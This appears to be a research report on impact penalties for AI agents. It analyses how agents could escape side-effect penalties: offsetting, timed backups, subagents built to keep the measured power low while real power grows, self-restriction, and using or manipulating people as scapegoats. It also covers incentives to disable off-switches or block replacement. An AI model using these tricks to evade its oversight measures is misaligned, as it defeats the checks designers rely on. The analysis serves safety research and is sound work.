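The inaction baseline leads to offsetting. In the vase world from the previous section, an episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent earns its reward of 50 by taking the vase off the belt on step 2, and the penalty is 2 for each step the vase is off the belt. If the agent leaves the vase in safety, the penalty totals 38 and its net reward is 12. If it puts the vase back on step 3, the penalty is about 2 and its net reward is about 48, but the vase breaks.

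Whether the agent offsets depends on the deviation measure. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, every measure that counted gains as well as losses led to offsetting when used with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt always counted as a change. The measures that counted only permanent losses did not. The agent could always have put the vase back, so moving it brought no penalty to offset.

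The web article *low impact* describes the same behavior on a larger scale. An AI told to cure cancer and otherwise change as little as possible might try to keep the annual number of deaths the same. It might even edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

An agent can offset an effect after the fact (*ex post*) by undoing it with a further action, as in the vase example. It can also arrange the offsetting beforehand (*ex ante*) by building something that will undo the effect, such as a machine that takes the vase off the belt at the press of a button and puts it back a moment later. The agent then only has to press the button to collect its reward.

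The stepwise baseline with rollouts stops the first kind of offsetting (see the previous section) but not the second. With the machine, the vase ends up broken in the rollouts both with and without the button press, so the agent is penalized only for the short time the vase spends off the belt. Building the machine adds little to the penalty, because nobody presses the button in a rollout of no-ops.

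Like an engineered backup, this machine is something the agent builds in advance to lower a later penalty. The machine returns the world to the baseline, while a backup changes the baseline to match what the agent is about to do. The inaction baseline stops the backup from lowering the penalty, because nothing the agent builds can alter a world in which it never acted. The machine still works because it alters the actual world.

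A harder case to classify is a cancer drug that also kills the patient on the day the cancer would have. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives almost no penalty for the death, since the patient dies on that day in both worlds. The agent did not build the backup cause, which is the disease, but only timed the harm to match it.

### Desirable offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is sometimes what people want. They use the front-door example from the previous section, in which an agent with the stepwise baseline has no reason to close the door on its way to the store, even though the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact. The agent is penalized only if the vase breaks, so it closes the door.

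The inaction baseline also leads the agent to avoid the harm in the two cases at the end of the previous section. Leaving aside any penalty for the journey itself, the driving agent now scores 50 if it stops at the light and 20 if it hits the pedestrian. The pond agent that earns 150 for testing the timer scores 150 if it then cancels the timer, but only 60 if it pumps the pond dry.

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the cases by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Keeping the vase unbroken is the purpose of taking it off the belt, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. Lindner and colleagues draw nearly the same line and explain the bad cases by how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but not the consequences that made the task worth doing. Those consequences still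 count as impact, so the agent undoes them.

Lindner and colleagues think the field needs a new baseline that allows the good kind of offsetting and prevents the bad kind. Krakovna and colleagues would instead allow both kinds and rely on the task reward to remove the incentive for the bad kind. They concede that nobody can list everything an agent should avoid, but think it reasonable to expect a designer to state what the task is meant to achieve.

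*Low impact* gives a reason to doubt that this is easy. If an AI cures cancer, hospital incomes will fall and the population will grow, and we wouldn't want the AI to prevent either. But exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much, because an AI tasked with painting cars pink could use self-replicating pink nanomachines, and their spread would be exempt too. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires knowledge of human values, and impact penalties appealed to designers partly because they seemed to need little of it.

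### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding every state in which the task is complete instead of the moment of completion. In the vase example, if the penalty is 2 per step, a reward of 3 for each step on which the vase is safe would be enough to make the agent leave it off the belt. This doesn't reopen the backup loophole, because the comparison world still contains no timer.

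Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose the operator of the pond wants water in a tank and gives the agent a reward of 10 on every step the tank is full, rather than only once. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a full tank is worth 1,000 in future reward. If the total penalty for emptying the pond is 100, as it is with the weighting described above, the agent will pump openly, without a timer. To prevent this, the designer has to make the penalty recur as often as the reward.

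Their second objection is that many tasks have no finished state and give reward at various steps. The third is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. The inaction baseline can already give weak protection against this. In one 2018 experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, penalties with this baseline that counted only losses let the agent disable its off-switch, while those that also counted gains prevented it. This is probably because the idle agent in the comparison world gets switched off, so staying on adds to the agent's options without removing any.

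### Restarting the baseline when reward arrives

Another remedy leaves the reward function unchanged and resets the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. Once the agent has earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt, the baseline is a world in which the vase is safe and the agent does nothing more, so putting the vase back counts as a new change. The agent on its way to the store earns nothing until it arrives, so its baseline is still the world in which it stayed at home, and it has a reason to close the door. This works only if rewards are rare and mark achievements, not small steps toward them.

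However, restarting the baseline can reopen the loophole, as the pond example shows. (This is original working, not a published result.) Suppose the agent can also earn 1 for sweeping the path. At step 1 it sets the timer to open the sluice late in step 3. At step 2 it sweeps the path, and the baseline restarts with the timer already running. Early in step 3 it pumps the pond dry.

| Step | What the agent does | Reward | Pond in the comparison world | Charge |
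|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the timer | 0 | Full, no timer | 1 |
| 2 | Sweeps the path | 1 | Full, no timer | 1 |
| | *Baseline restarts* | | | |
| 3 | Pumps, just before the sluice opens | 10 | Empty by the end of the step | 0 |

The agent scores 9. Sweeping alone would have scored 1, and sweeping followed by open pumping would have scored −89. The small reward matters only because it brings the timer into the baseline.

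The designer can fix this by comparing two inaction rollouts at each restart, one from the current state and one from the old baseline. In the comparison at the end of step 2, the pond empties in the first rollout and stays full in the second, so the agent receives a penalty of 100 for the timer before the new baseline takes effect. The penalties then add up over the periods between restarts as they did over single steps in the previous section.

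But the rollouts also have to be long enough. If each one runs for $k$ steps, the agent can set the sluice to open more than $k$ steps after it sweeps the path, wait, and pump on the step when the sluice opens. The agent also partly controls when the baseline restarts, because it chooses when to sweep. If a task gives a small reward on every step, the baseline restarts on every step and becomes the stepwise baseline.

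### Limited windows

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next $\tau$ steps, and the penalty compares the result with $\tau$ steps of inaction. Within that window, the penalty works like the inaction baseline and gives the agent the same incentive to offset. They think this incentive may be acceptable and even useful over a short period, since people want a robot to close the door behind it. The penalty doesn't cover effects that arrive after the window.

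They consider offsetting more dangerous over a long period, because other people may have made plans that depend on something the agent changed years ago, and reversing the change could do severe harm. The agent may have made that change before it had an impact penalty, or because the reward outweighed the penalty at the time. Either way, the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to reverse the change, even if people now rely on it.

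A limited window fails the pond test in much the same way as a restarting baseline, and the agent doesn't need a second task. Let $\tau$ be 10. If the agent sets the timer at step 5 and pumps at step 6, both actions fall within the first window and the penalty is 100. If it sets the timer at step 10, with the sluice due to open late in step 11, the pond is still full when the first window closes, so the penalty is only 1, for the timer. The second window's baseline includes the timer, so the agent can pump early in step 11 without further penalty, and it scores 9.

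A longer window gives the agent fewer chances to do this, but it still gets one at the end of every window. An agent that discounts the future heavily will not plan the trick a thousand steps ahead, but it will have just as much reason to use it once the boundary is one step away. The trick stops being worthwhile only if the agent doesn't care about reward beyond the current window, because a backup that goes off in the next window is then no use to it.

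### "Never acted" for an agent in long-term use

An episode in a grid world has a clear first step, but an agent that runs for years may go through restarts and software updates, and someone has to decide which of them counts as the start. If the operator of the pond restarts the agent every night and takes a new baseline each time, the comparison goes back only one day, whatever the designer intended. The agent can then escape the penalty by setting the timer on Monday evening and pumping on Tuesday morning.

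Doing nothing from the start can also be a bad baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. The car would crash if the agent then did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which the AI was never turned on, avoids this because the human would presumably have kept driving. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Kosoy proposed a related reference point in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a human. It is the expected performance of an agent that always does so.

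The AI's existence can also change the world before it does anything, for instance because people know it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest confining it so that nobody outside can tell whether it is active. Any visible difference between the two worlds must then come from the AI's decisions.

The harder problem is what people would do if the AI never came on. They built it because they wanted something done, so they would probably look for the fault and try again, or conclude that the design doesn't work and try another. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that people would likely try turning the AI on again. The second attempt would then be a backup cause in the comparison world, even though nobody set it up to escape a penalty. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that, if the pond agent had never run, its operator would have used another system to pump the pond.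 The expected damage in the comparison world is $100p$, so the penalty for pumping is $100(1-p)$, and the agent gains overall whenever $p$ is above 0.9.

The replacement may also have an impact penalty. Its actions then depend on what would happen if it did nothing, which may involve a third system, and it isn't clear where this chain ends.

*low impact* credits Stuart Armstrong with a related observation about two AIs that share a task, each of which would take over if the other stopped. Each finds that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so neither is penalized for an impact that may be very large. A designer can fix this case by comparing with a world in which neither AI runs, but the people who wanted the work done would still be in that world and might get it done another way.

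Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI ignore later attempts to switch it on. The comparison world would then be one in which people leave the machine off and carry on as before. But this brings back interference. Suppose the pond agent does nothing, and its operator replaces it with a system that drains the pond. In the comparison world there is no replacement and the pond is full, so if the penalty still applies to the idle agent, it receives a penalty of 100 for what the new system did. This gives the agent a reason to prevent the operator from replacing it.

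## Building another agent as the backup

A timer does one thing at one moment, so an agent that relies on one has to work out in advance when the comparison will happen. A machine that chooses its own actions is more flexible, and it can also do the later act in the agent's place. Suppose the pond's operator gives the agent a reward of 10 for pumped water no matter who pumps it. The agent builds a pumping robot, switches it on and does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares what the agent does at each step with doing nothing, so the penalty $r$ for the later act is exactly zero. The agent comes out ahead whenever the penalty for building the robot is below 10.

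The robot is a subagent, a separate agent that the original agent builds. Stuart Armstrong analyzed subagents in a series of forum posts in early 2020, focusing mainly on attainable utility preservation. This measure, from Turner and colleagues, penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

### The teleporter corridor

Armstrong's first example, in the forum post *Appendix*, puts a robot in a very long corridor with a blue button that earns it a reward. Every three squares, an alcove has a glowing square one or two squares in. A robot that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. This ability represents becoming very powerful.

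To prevent this, the designer adds an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's ability to achieve that goal depends on how many moves it is from the nearest glowing square, which is two at the start. If the penalty weight is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest one.

Now suppose the robot can build a subagent from nearby parts. While it works, the robot stays two moves from a glowing square, and its quickest way to reach the red button is still to go to that square and teleport itself. Its ability to reach the button has not changed, so it incurs no penalty. The subagent then walks to the glowing square and teleports to the blue button. If the reward requires the original robot to be there, the subagent can carry the robot with it. The plan is worthwhile as long as walking would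 take at least three turns longer than building.

The subagent can also keep the original robot's penalty low afterward. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the subagent can take the original robot apart. If it covers losses too, the subagent can commit to teleporting the robot to the red button within two turns of a request. The robot never makes the request, but because it could, its ability stays the same. In the comments on the post, Armstrong explains that the subagent has the same goal as the robot, including the penalty. But the penalty refers to the original robot's ability, which the subagent can adjust without limiting its own.

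### Building the subagent free of charge

Armstrong's fuller analysis uses a small grid with two buttons. The agent gets a reward of 1 when a robot first moves onto the blue button, in the east. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first moves onto the red button. Moving onto the red button stands for something the designer doesn't want the agent to be able to do. The agent moves one square per turn, can handle objects in the eight squares around it, and starts next to three parts that fit together into a subagent.

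With a discount factor of $\gamma$, an agent that is $n$ moves from the red button has an ability of

$$V(s) = \gamma^{n}$$

to achieve the auxiliary goal. It starts 8 moves away, so its ability is $\gamma^8$, or about 0.923 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The penalty depends on how far $V$ in the actual state differs from $V$ in the baseline state.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent can build the subagent in an order that never changes $V$. It first assembles the body without legs. This body can't move, so it doesn't help the agent reach the red button, and the agent's best route is still to walk there. The agent then programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. Finally, it attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. If the red button is within two moves, the agent could still press it before the subagent acts, so $V$ is the same as before.

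If the button is farther away, the agent must program the subagent more carefully. The value $V$ describes what would happen if the agent set out to press the red button by the best available method. The agent therefore programs the subagent to help or hinder it in that case by just enough to keep $V$ constant. Once it is clear that the agent is not heading for the red button, the subagent can act freely.

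Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing, and Armstrong shows that this defeats every impact measure, including those that don't refer to the agent. If the agent's latest action was the no-op, the actual state and the stepwise baseline are the same, so any measure of the distance between them is zero. The proof assumes a world without chance. With chance, two runs of the same inaction can differ, so the penalty also picks up random variation. The proof covers only the time after the subagent exists. Armstrong shows by example that the agent can build one without penalty.

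### Rollouts that follow another policy

The examples so far use the one-step comparison, without rollouts. Armstrong also considers a broader version of the inaction rollout, which assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi_0$ that need not be inaction.

If $\pi_0$ differs from what the agent will really do, the agent can give the subagent two rules:

- As long as the agent follows $\pi_0$, preserve its ability to reach the red button, and otherwise do anything.
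- As soon as the agent departs from $\pi_0$, do anything.

Both rollouts assume that the agent follows $\pi_0$, so the subagent keeps $V$ at the right value in both, and the penalty for building the subagent is zero. In reality the agent departs from $\pi_0$ by doing nothing. From the first turn on which the agent's action differs from $\pi_0$'s, the subagent no longer has to keep $V$ at that value.

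The trick fails if $\pi_0$ is itself the no-op, because the agent's actual behavior then matches the rollout and the subagent cannot tell the two apart. Armstrong at first thought that the agent could get around this with a harmless signal, such as spinning on the spot, but a commenter pointed out that the agent would be penalized for the spin. The penalty would compare a future in which the agent spins and then waits, with the subagent unrestrained, to one in which the agent only waits and the subagent behaves. Armstrong agreed and corrected his post. In the notation used earlier for full rollouts, the predicted damage $W$ jumps on the step when the agent spins, so the penalty applies at that step.

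### When the measure does not refer to the agent

With the inaction baseline, the agent gains nothing from standing still after it has built a subagent, because the comparison world contains no subagent. Whether the penalty works then depends on the deviation measure.

Armstrong shows that building a subagent makes no difference to the penalty if the measure is not agent-relative. For example, the measure he proposed with Levinstein tracks billions of different variables, and the penalty is the same whether the agent or its subagent shifts them. The pumping robot likewise leaves the pond empty, and the agent's penalty is 100. Armstrong allows one technical exception, in which the agent sends a subagent to work somewhere so remote that its actions affect none of the variables. But an agent that could travel there itself would have the same reason to go.

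This holds whether or not the designer can recognize a subagent, since the penalty depends only on the state of the pond.

### From limits on ability to limits on conduct

The result is different for agent-relative measures. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the agent is penalized when it is fewer than 8 moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes right by the red one, so to avoid the penalty the agent has to take a winding corridor that takes 28 turns to get through. Its discounted reward is then $\gamma^{28}$, or about 0.755.

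A subagent can take the short corridor in 9 turns. If the agent builds the subagent in 5 turns, the reward is $\gamma^{14}$, or about 0.869. The plan gives a higher reward than the long walk as long as building takes fewer than 19 turns. On the way, the subagent stands one square from the red button and could press it on its next move. The agent is 8 moves away, so its own ability to press the button is still $\gamma^8$ and it incurs no penalty.

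In this layout, a one-way door beside the blue button stops the agent from walking back toward the red button once it has gone through. If the designer removes the door, the agent is penalized even if it takes the long route, because it ends up too close to the red button. Building a subagent and staying at home then scores higher than any other way to get the blue button pressed.

The agent still has to program the subagent to go around the red button. If the subagent's path ran over the button, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. Its ability to achieve that goal would then rise toward 1 as the subagent approached, and the agent would be penalized for the increase.

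Armstrong illustrates the remaining limit with a different auxiliary goal, achieved only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can cross the button without penalty by pausing on it for one extra turn, because it only has to leave the goal unachieved. The agent would be penalized for doing the same, because its ability is defined by the best it could do, and from the button it could easily stay for an odd number of turns.

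### Giving up control

The agent gets this benefit only if it can't command the subagent. Suppose the subagent is next to the red button and would obey a shout of "go south". The agent's best way to achieve the auxiliary goal would be to shout, and the red button would go down one turn later. Its ability would be $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^8$, and it would be penalized for the difference. So the agent has to program the subagent early, before the subagent can move, and make the program hard to change. If the agent could still rewrite the program when the subagent was nearly finished, that option would also add to its ability.

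An obvious fix is for the penalty to count the subagent's abilities as well as the agent's own. The designer would then need to define a subagent, and Armstrong uses a boulder to show how hard that is. The agent could roll a boulder down the short corridor onto the blue button, passing the red button on the way. We wouldn't ask how well the boulder could reach the red button by turning south, because its momentum fixes its path. But a subagent's program fixes its path just as firmly, and Armstrong sees no principled difference between the two. The pond timer is more like the boulder than the robot, but it still works as a backup.

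The designer could avoid the definition by basing the penalty on what anyone in the environment could achieve. One commenter objected that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. Another disagreed and thought the idea might be decent when the agent can't observe the whole state of the world.

### What the penalty still guarantees

Armstrong also gives a general argument, which is a proof and doesn't depend on the grid. For each auxiliary goal $k$, consider three quantities. Let $v_k$ be the reward that the agent and the subagent will actually collect under that goal, given what they really do. Let $V_k^{A}$ be the most that could result if the agent chose its policy for the sake of goal $k$ and the subagent responded as its program dictates. Let $V_k^{AS}$ be the most that could result if both of them pursued goal $k$. Then

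$$v_k \;\le\; V_k^{A} \;\le\; V_k^{AS}$$

The left inequality holds because the agent's actual policy is one of the policies it could have chosen. The right inequality holds because two machines that both pursue the goal can do anything that one of them could do while the other follows its programmed response.

An agent-relative penalty applies to the middle quantity, $V_k^{A}$. If it penalizes losses, $V_k^{A}$ can't fall far below its baseline value without a penalty, and $V_k^{AS}$ is at least as large, so the pair can't become weak either. If it penalizes gains, $V_k^{A}$ can't rise far above the baseline, which limits $v_k$, but $V_k^{AS}$ can still grow. When the subagent stands next to the red button, $v_k$ is 0, $V_k^{A}$ is about 0.923 and $V_k^{AS}$ is 0.99.

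Turner and colleagues penalize both gains and losses of power. A subagent therefore lets the agent escape the part of the penalty that limits its power, but not the part that stops it from becoming too weak. Armstrong remarks that the reverse would have been better for an agent that is supposed to have a low impact.

Another of his layouts shows why the limit on losses holds. The agent starts 15 moves from the red button and has to give up its own legs to build the subagent, because the available parts don't include any. Without legs it can't reach the red button, so its ability falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero and it receives a penalty of about 0.86. Sending the subagent to press the red button within 15 turns only postpones the penalty, because the button works only once and after that nobody can achieve the goal. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent will obey an order to press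 the red button, in which case the agent has kept its ability in another form.

To escape a two-sided penalty, the agent needs a subagent that obeys within limits. If the agent starts 8 moves from the red button, it gives the subagent the only set of legs and programs the subagent to press the button exactly 8 turns after being asked. The agent's ability to press the button stays at $\gamma^8$, although the subagent could be much faster. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but always carries a bank card.

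### How far the results extend

Armstrong summarized the results in two tables, combined here. The stepwise column is for penalties without inaction rollouts.

| What the measure charges for | Example | Can the agent build a subagent? | Neutralized with the stepwise baseline? | Neutralized with the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world | Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables | Yes | Yes | No |
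| The agent's loss of ability | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent's gain in ability | Attainable utility preservation (the half that limits power) | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The inequalities show that a penalty on gains doesn't limit what the agent and its subagent could do together, but it is still a conjecture that an agent in a complicated world can build a subagent that exploits this. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent has to respect a limit for each one. It also has to make up for whatever the agent used up in building it, and the agent has to avoid putting it where it would block the agent's own way.

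Armstrong thinks a capable agent would manage to build a subagent that meets the constraints. He found such programs by hand for small cases, and an intelligent subagent would have far more ways to meet the constraints. The agent also doesn't need to reduce the penalty to zero, since almost anything useful incurs some penalty and the subagent only has to incur a smaller one. These arguments are reasonable, but Armstrong worked out each plan in these examples himself, and no agent learned to build a subagent.

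The auxiliary goals determine how much the remaining limit on $v_k$ matters. Armstrong and Levinstein intended their variables to register almost any attempt by an AI to expand its influence. Turner and colleagues allow random goals, and Armstrong expects that a subagent could become very powerful before it noticeably raised the reward under any of them. The subagent could then control those rewards directly and keep them at whatever level the penalty requires.

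One commenter on *Appendix*, who was then writing a series of essays on impact measures, agreed that the underlying problem exists. He described it as an agent causing the formal measure of its power to stop matching its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in the field.

### Whether the agent pays when it builds the subagent

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Vika objected to his framing of the problem. She argued that subagents are a case of delayed effects, which the stepwise baseline is supposed to penalize through inaction rollouts.

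She gave two reasons why the rollouts in his example missed the subagent. As she read it, the auxiliary goal rewarded only the agent itself for pressing the red button, and the subagent never went near the button anyway. If the goal had counted presses by anyone and the subagent had pressed the button, the agent would have been penalized when it created the subagent. So the agent can avoid the penalty only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and the designer can pick goals that any subagent would achieve. One such goal is to reach any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If the agent builds nothing and waits, the world stays in that state, but a working subagent soon changes it.

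In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answered that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. Vika replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state. She seems to be right, but the penalty would be small. In a measure based on ability, an agent that can leave the starting state in one move can already get nearly all the value of this goal, so its ability is only slightly higher once a subagent has changed the world.

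Armstrong also argued that penalizing the agent for building a subagent isn't enough to prevent it. Doing nothing forever would always incur a smaller penalty than building a subagent, but the designer will set the penalty's weight low enough to permit useful work. An intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary rewards much more precisely than the agent's ordinary actions can, so building one may incur a smaller penalty than any safe and useful alternative.

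How serious this is depends on the measure. If the measure isn't agent-relative and the rollouts are complete, the cancellation described earlier applies, and the agent is penalized in advance for all the damage the subagent will do. A subagent that does the job with less measured damage is then doing what the designer asked, to the extent that the measure captures what people care about. With an agent-relative measure, the rollouts still compare only the agent's own ability, and the subagent can keep that ability the same in every rollout.

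Vika and Armstrong agreed that building a subagent in effect moves the agent to an inaction baseline. Vika pointed out that an agent may have reason to do this even if it has no harm to hide. On a winding road, the default is a crash, so a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes every turn of the wheel if the measure counts any difference from the default. If the penalty is 30 per bend and there are 20 bends, the agent gets a total penalty of 600 for driving safely. If it builds an autopilot before setting off, it gets one penalty for the effects of the trip and none at the bends. Vika called this a general flaw in inaction rollouts that still needed fixing.

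Armstrong concluded that his results for the inaction baseline carry over to the stepwise baseline with rollouts. In the teleporter corridor, neither the original robot nor its subagent can press the red button without a penalty. The original robot also can't gain the power to teleport, but the subagent can.

### Restricting oneself

An agent can get this advantage without a second machine. An agent-relative penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by giving up some of its own options. Armstrong considers a subagent a particularly flexible way to do this. In the extreme case, the agent builds a larger machine around itself and programs it to obey orders only in circumstances that will never arise. The larger machine does whatever the agent wants without being ordered to, so the result is effectively the same agent with a weaker penalty.

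In the two-button grid, an agent that disabled its own ability to turn while walking could go straight down the short corridor. It would pass the red button without being able to reach it, so its ability to press the button would never rise.

Another of Armstrong's grids allows exact figures. The blue button is 8 steps east of the robot, and the red button is 3 squares south of the midpoint of that path. The robot therefore starts 7 moves from the red button, comes within 3 of it, and ends 7 away again. With the stepwise baseline, a red-button reward of $p$, and penalties added up without discounting, walking straight to the blue button costs

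$$2p\,(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next $m$ turns, without using up a turn to do so. Its quickest way to the red button is then to wait above it until the block ends and go down three squares, which takes $m + 3$ turns. The robot receives a one-time penalty of $p\,(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{m+3})$ for blocking itself. While the block lasts, walking east brings the robot no closer to pressing the red button, so the walk adds no penalty.

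Armstrong uses a block of more than 30 turns and claims that it beats walking without one, but that is true only if the discount factor is below about 0.91. A 12-turn block is long enough to cover the walk, and it beats walking without one at any discount factor. The 12-turn figure is this report's own calculation. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and both buttons worth 1, the scores are as follows.

| What the robot does | Reward | Penalty | Score |
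|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks straight to the blue button | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Blocks itself for 12 turns, then walks | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The penalty would have kept the robot at home if it had been unable to restrict itself. With the restriction in place, it takes the same path past the red button and ends up with more reward than if it had stayed home. The two baselines that leave out the agent's actions give it a similar incentive. They penalize the robot whenever it is fewer than 7 turns from the red button, so it would accept a small loss of reward to make sure that it never is.

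An engineered backup and a self-imposed restriction both reduce the agent's penalty by changing what its conduct is compared with, while the conduct itself stays the same. The backup changes what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the restriction changes what the agent could have done. The restriction also doesn't hinder the robot in practice, since it had no reason to go south.

### Preferences that change over time

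Armstrong describes such an agent as time-inconsistent, meaning that its current preferences differ from those its future self will have. People who know they will break a diet may keep sweets out of the house to stop their future selves from eating them. The robot is odder because it gives up only moves that its future self would never make. Armstrong worries that others can exploit an inconsistent agent, for example by charging it for restrictions that bring it no other benefit.

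He traced the problem to the definition of ability. If a penalty depends only on the current state and a baseline state, it works like an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximizes it has no reason to limit its own actions. The stepwise baseline also depends on the previous state, but this is common in reward functions and does no harm. The penalty becomes inconsistent when it depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, because the agent can then change the penalty by changing that set of actions.

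The result is weaker than it looks, as Armstrong himself points out. A designer can describe a robot that can't go south either as having fewer actions or as having all its actions but being in a state where the action "south" does nothing. Under the second description, the penalty depends only on states and the agent is formally consistent. It will still block itself, because it prefers the state in which the block is on, so its consistency does not protect anyone from what it does on its way to the blue button.

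One commenter described an extreme version, in which the agent convinces whatever system calculates the penalty that it will always follow the least-penalized policy that achieves its goal. The system would then drop every other action from the calculation, and the agent would avoid the penalty by a promise alone. Another commenter saw a possible benefit in milder cases, where an agent gives up general abilities and keeps only the narrow ones its task requires, which is roughly what a designer of low-impact systems would want.

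## Using other people's choices as the backup

A person can also serve as the backup. Suppose the agent tells a neighbour at step 1 that the pond is full and unguarded, and he decides to pump it dry for his fields at step 3. At step 2 the agent pumps the pond dry first and earns 10. As with the timer, this adds no penalty if the comparison is with a no-op at step 2. Setting the timer counted as a change of 1, but telling somebody a fact may not count as a change, in which case the agent scores 10.

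A timer or a robot that the agent built does only what the agent arranged, but the neighbour chooses whether to act. If the penalty counts his choice as an effect of the agent, the agent is penalised for whatever people do after hearing from it, but if his choice is left out, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting him to do the damage.

Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, studied this problem in 2018, in the forum post on clinginess that contains the asteroid example.

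### Clinginess and scapegoating

Turner calls an agent clingy when it stops other people from having effects, as well as limiting its own. One example is the agent that stops the farmer from draining her pond. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to do this, but only for things people would have done anyway. Nobody reacts to the agent in the baseline, because it never acts there, so the penalty counts every reaction as a difference the agent made.

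Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for clearing an overgrown path to the pond. Neighbours will then use the path to fetch water, causing damage of 30, so clearing the path scores −20. If the agent also padlocks the gate, which counts as a change of 1, it scores 9. One commenter on Turner's post imagined an AI that develops a cure for cancer but keeps it secret, because publishing it would have the side effect of curing people.

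Scapegoating is the opposite failure, in which an agent escapes a penalty by getting other agents to produce the effect, as in the neighbour example.

The limits of an agent's responsibility are hard to define. Turner considers a person who might light a small forest fire, persuade someone else to light it, incite it unintentionally, set off a chain of events that convinces someone to light it, or cause it through a butterfly effect. Turner doubts that responsibility differs much between these cases if the person knows exactly what will follow from their actions. In each case, the fire happens if the person acts and doesn't happen if they refrain.

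### Turner's formulas for separating the agent's effects

Turner looks for a rule to determine which effects a machine $M$ is responsible for when a human $H$ is also acting. He assumes that the machine can identify every other agent around it and predict exactly what each would do. Let $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of all effects, immediate and delayed, that result if the human follows policy $\pi_H$ and the machine follows policy $\pi_M$. Let $\pi_M^{:t}$ be the policy of following $\pi_M$ for $t$ steps and then doing nothing.

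If each party makes only one choice, the machine should pay for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)-\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M^{:0})$$

The penalty subtracts every effect that would have happened anyway. In Turner's example, a panel has one button that razes a city for a reward of 0.001 and another that does nothing. The city would survive if the agent did nothing, so the agent is penalized for razing it.

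When the parties choose repeatedly, the human can respond to what the machine does. Turner first supposes that nobody's actions change the options that anyone has later, or what those options do. He writes $\pi_H|\pi_M$ for what the human would do after seeing the machine carry out its policy, and the machine pays for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)-\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\,\pi_M^{:0})$$

The penalty compares what actually happens with a case where the machine does nothing but the human behaves as if it had acted. If the human presses a dangerous button of his own because he saw the machine press one, his button's effects occur in both cases, so the penalty does not count them.

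This fails when the machine's actions change the human's surroundings. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to where the human can reach it, and he decides to break it. In the comparison he still tries to break it, but the vase is out of reach and survives, so the machine is penalized for his decision.

Turner therefore goes through the machine's plan one step at a time. For each step $t$, he compares a run in which the machine stops after $t$ actions with a run in which it stops after $t-1$. This exempts the human's decisions only if he behaves in the same way in both runs. With $h_t$ for how he would behave having seen only the first $t-1$ actions, the machine pays for

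$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)\;\cap\;\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\text{effects}(h_t,\pi_M^{:t})-\text{effects}(h_t,\pi_M^{:t-1})\Big]$$

At step 1, the human in both runs doesn't know about the push, so he leaves the vase alone. At later steps, the vase is within his reach in both runs and he breaks it in both, so the machine receives no penalty.

The overlap with $\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)$ removes harm that occurs only because the machine stops partway through a run, such as the breaking of a falling vase that the machine would have caught. Turner notes that the number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people.

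The rule also exempts the neighbour by the pond. When the agent speaks to him, the rule compares two runs in which he knows nothing of the water, so the penalty is zero. When the agent pumps, the neighbour is about to drain the pond in both runs, so there is again no penalty unless the designer requires effects to match in timing as well as kind. In that case, pumping a step early incurs the full penalty of 100. But if the agent is rewarded for pumped water no matter who pumps it, it can let the neighbour pump and score 10.

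### The argument for a trade-off

Turner concluded that the rule cures clinginess but becomes useless to the extent that the machine can manipulate people. He suspected that any penalty faces this choice. His argument has five premises:

- A penalty either counts what people do in reaction to the agent or leaves it out.
- If it counts their reactions, the agent has a reason to prevent them.
- If it leaves their reactions out, the agent has a reason to get people to do the damage.
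- A penalty that counted only coerced or manipulated reactions would need a way to recognize them, and no rule can do that without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.
- An impact penalty should not depend on such judgments.

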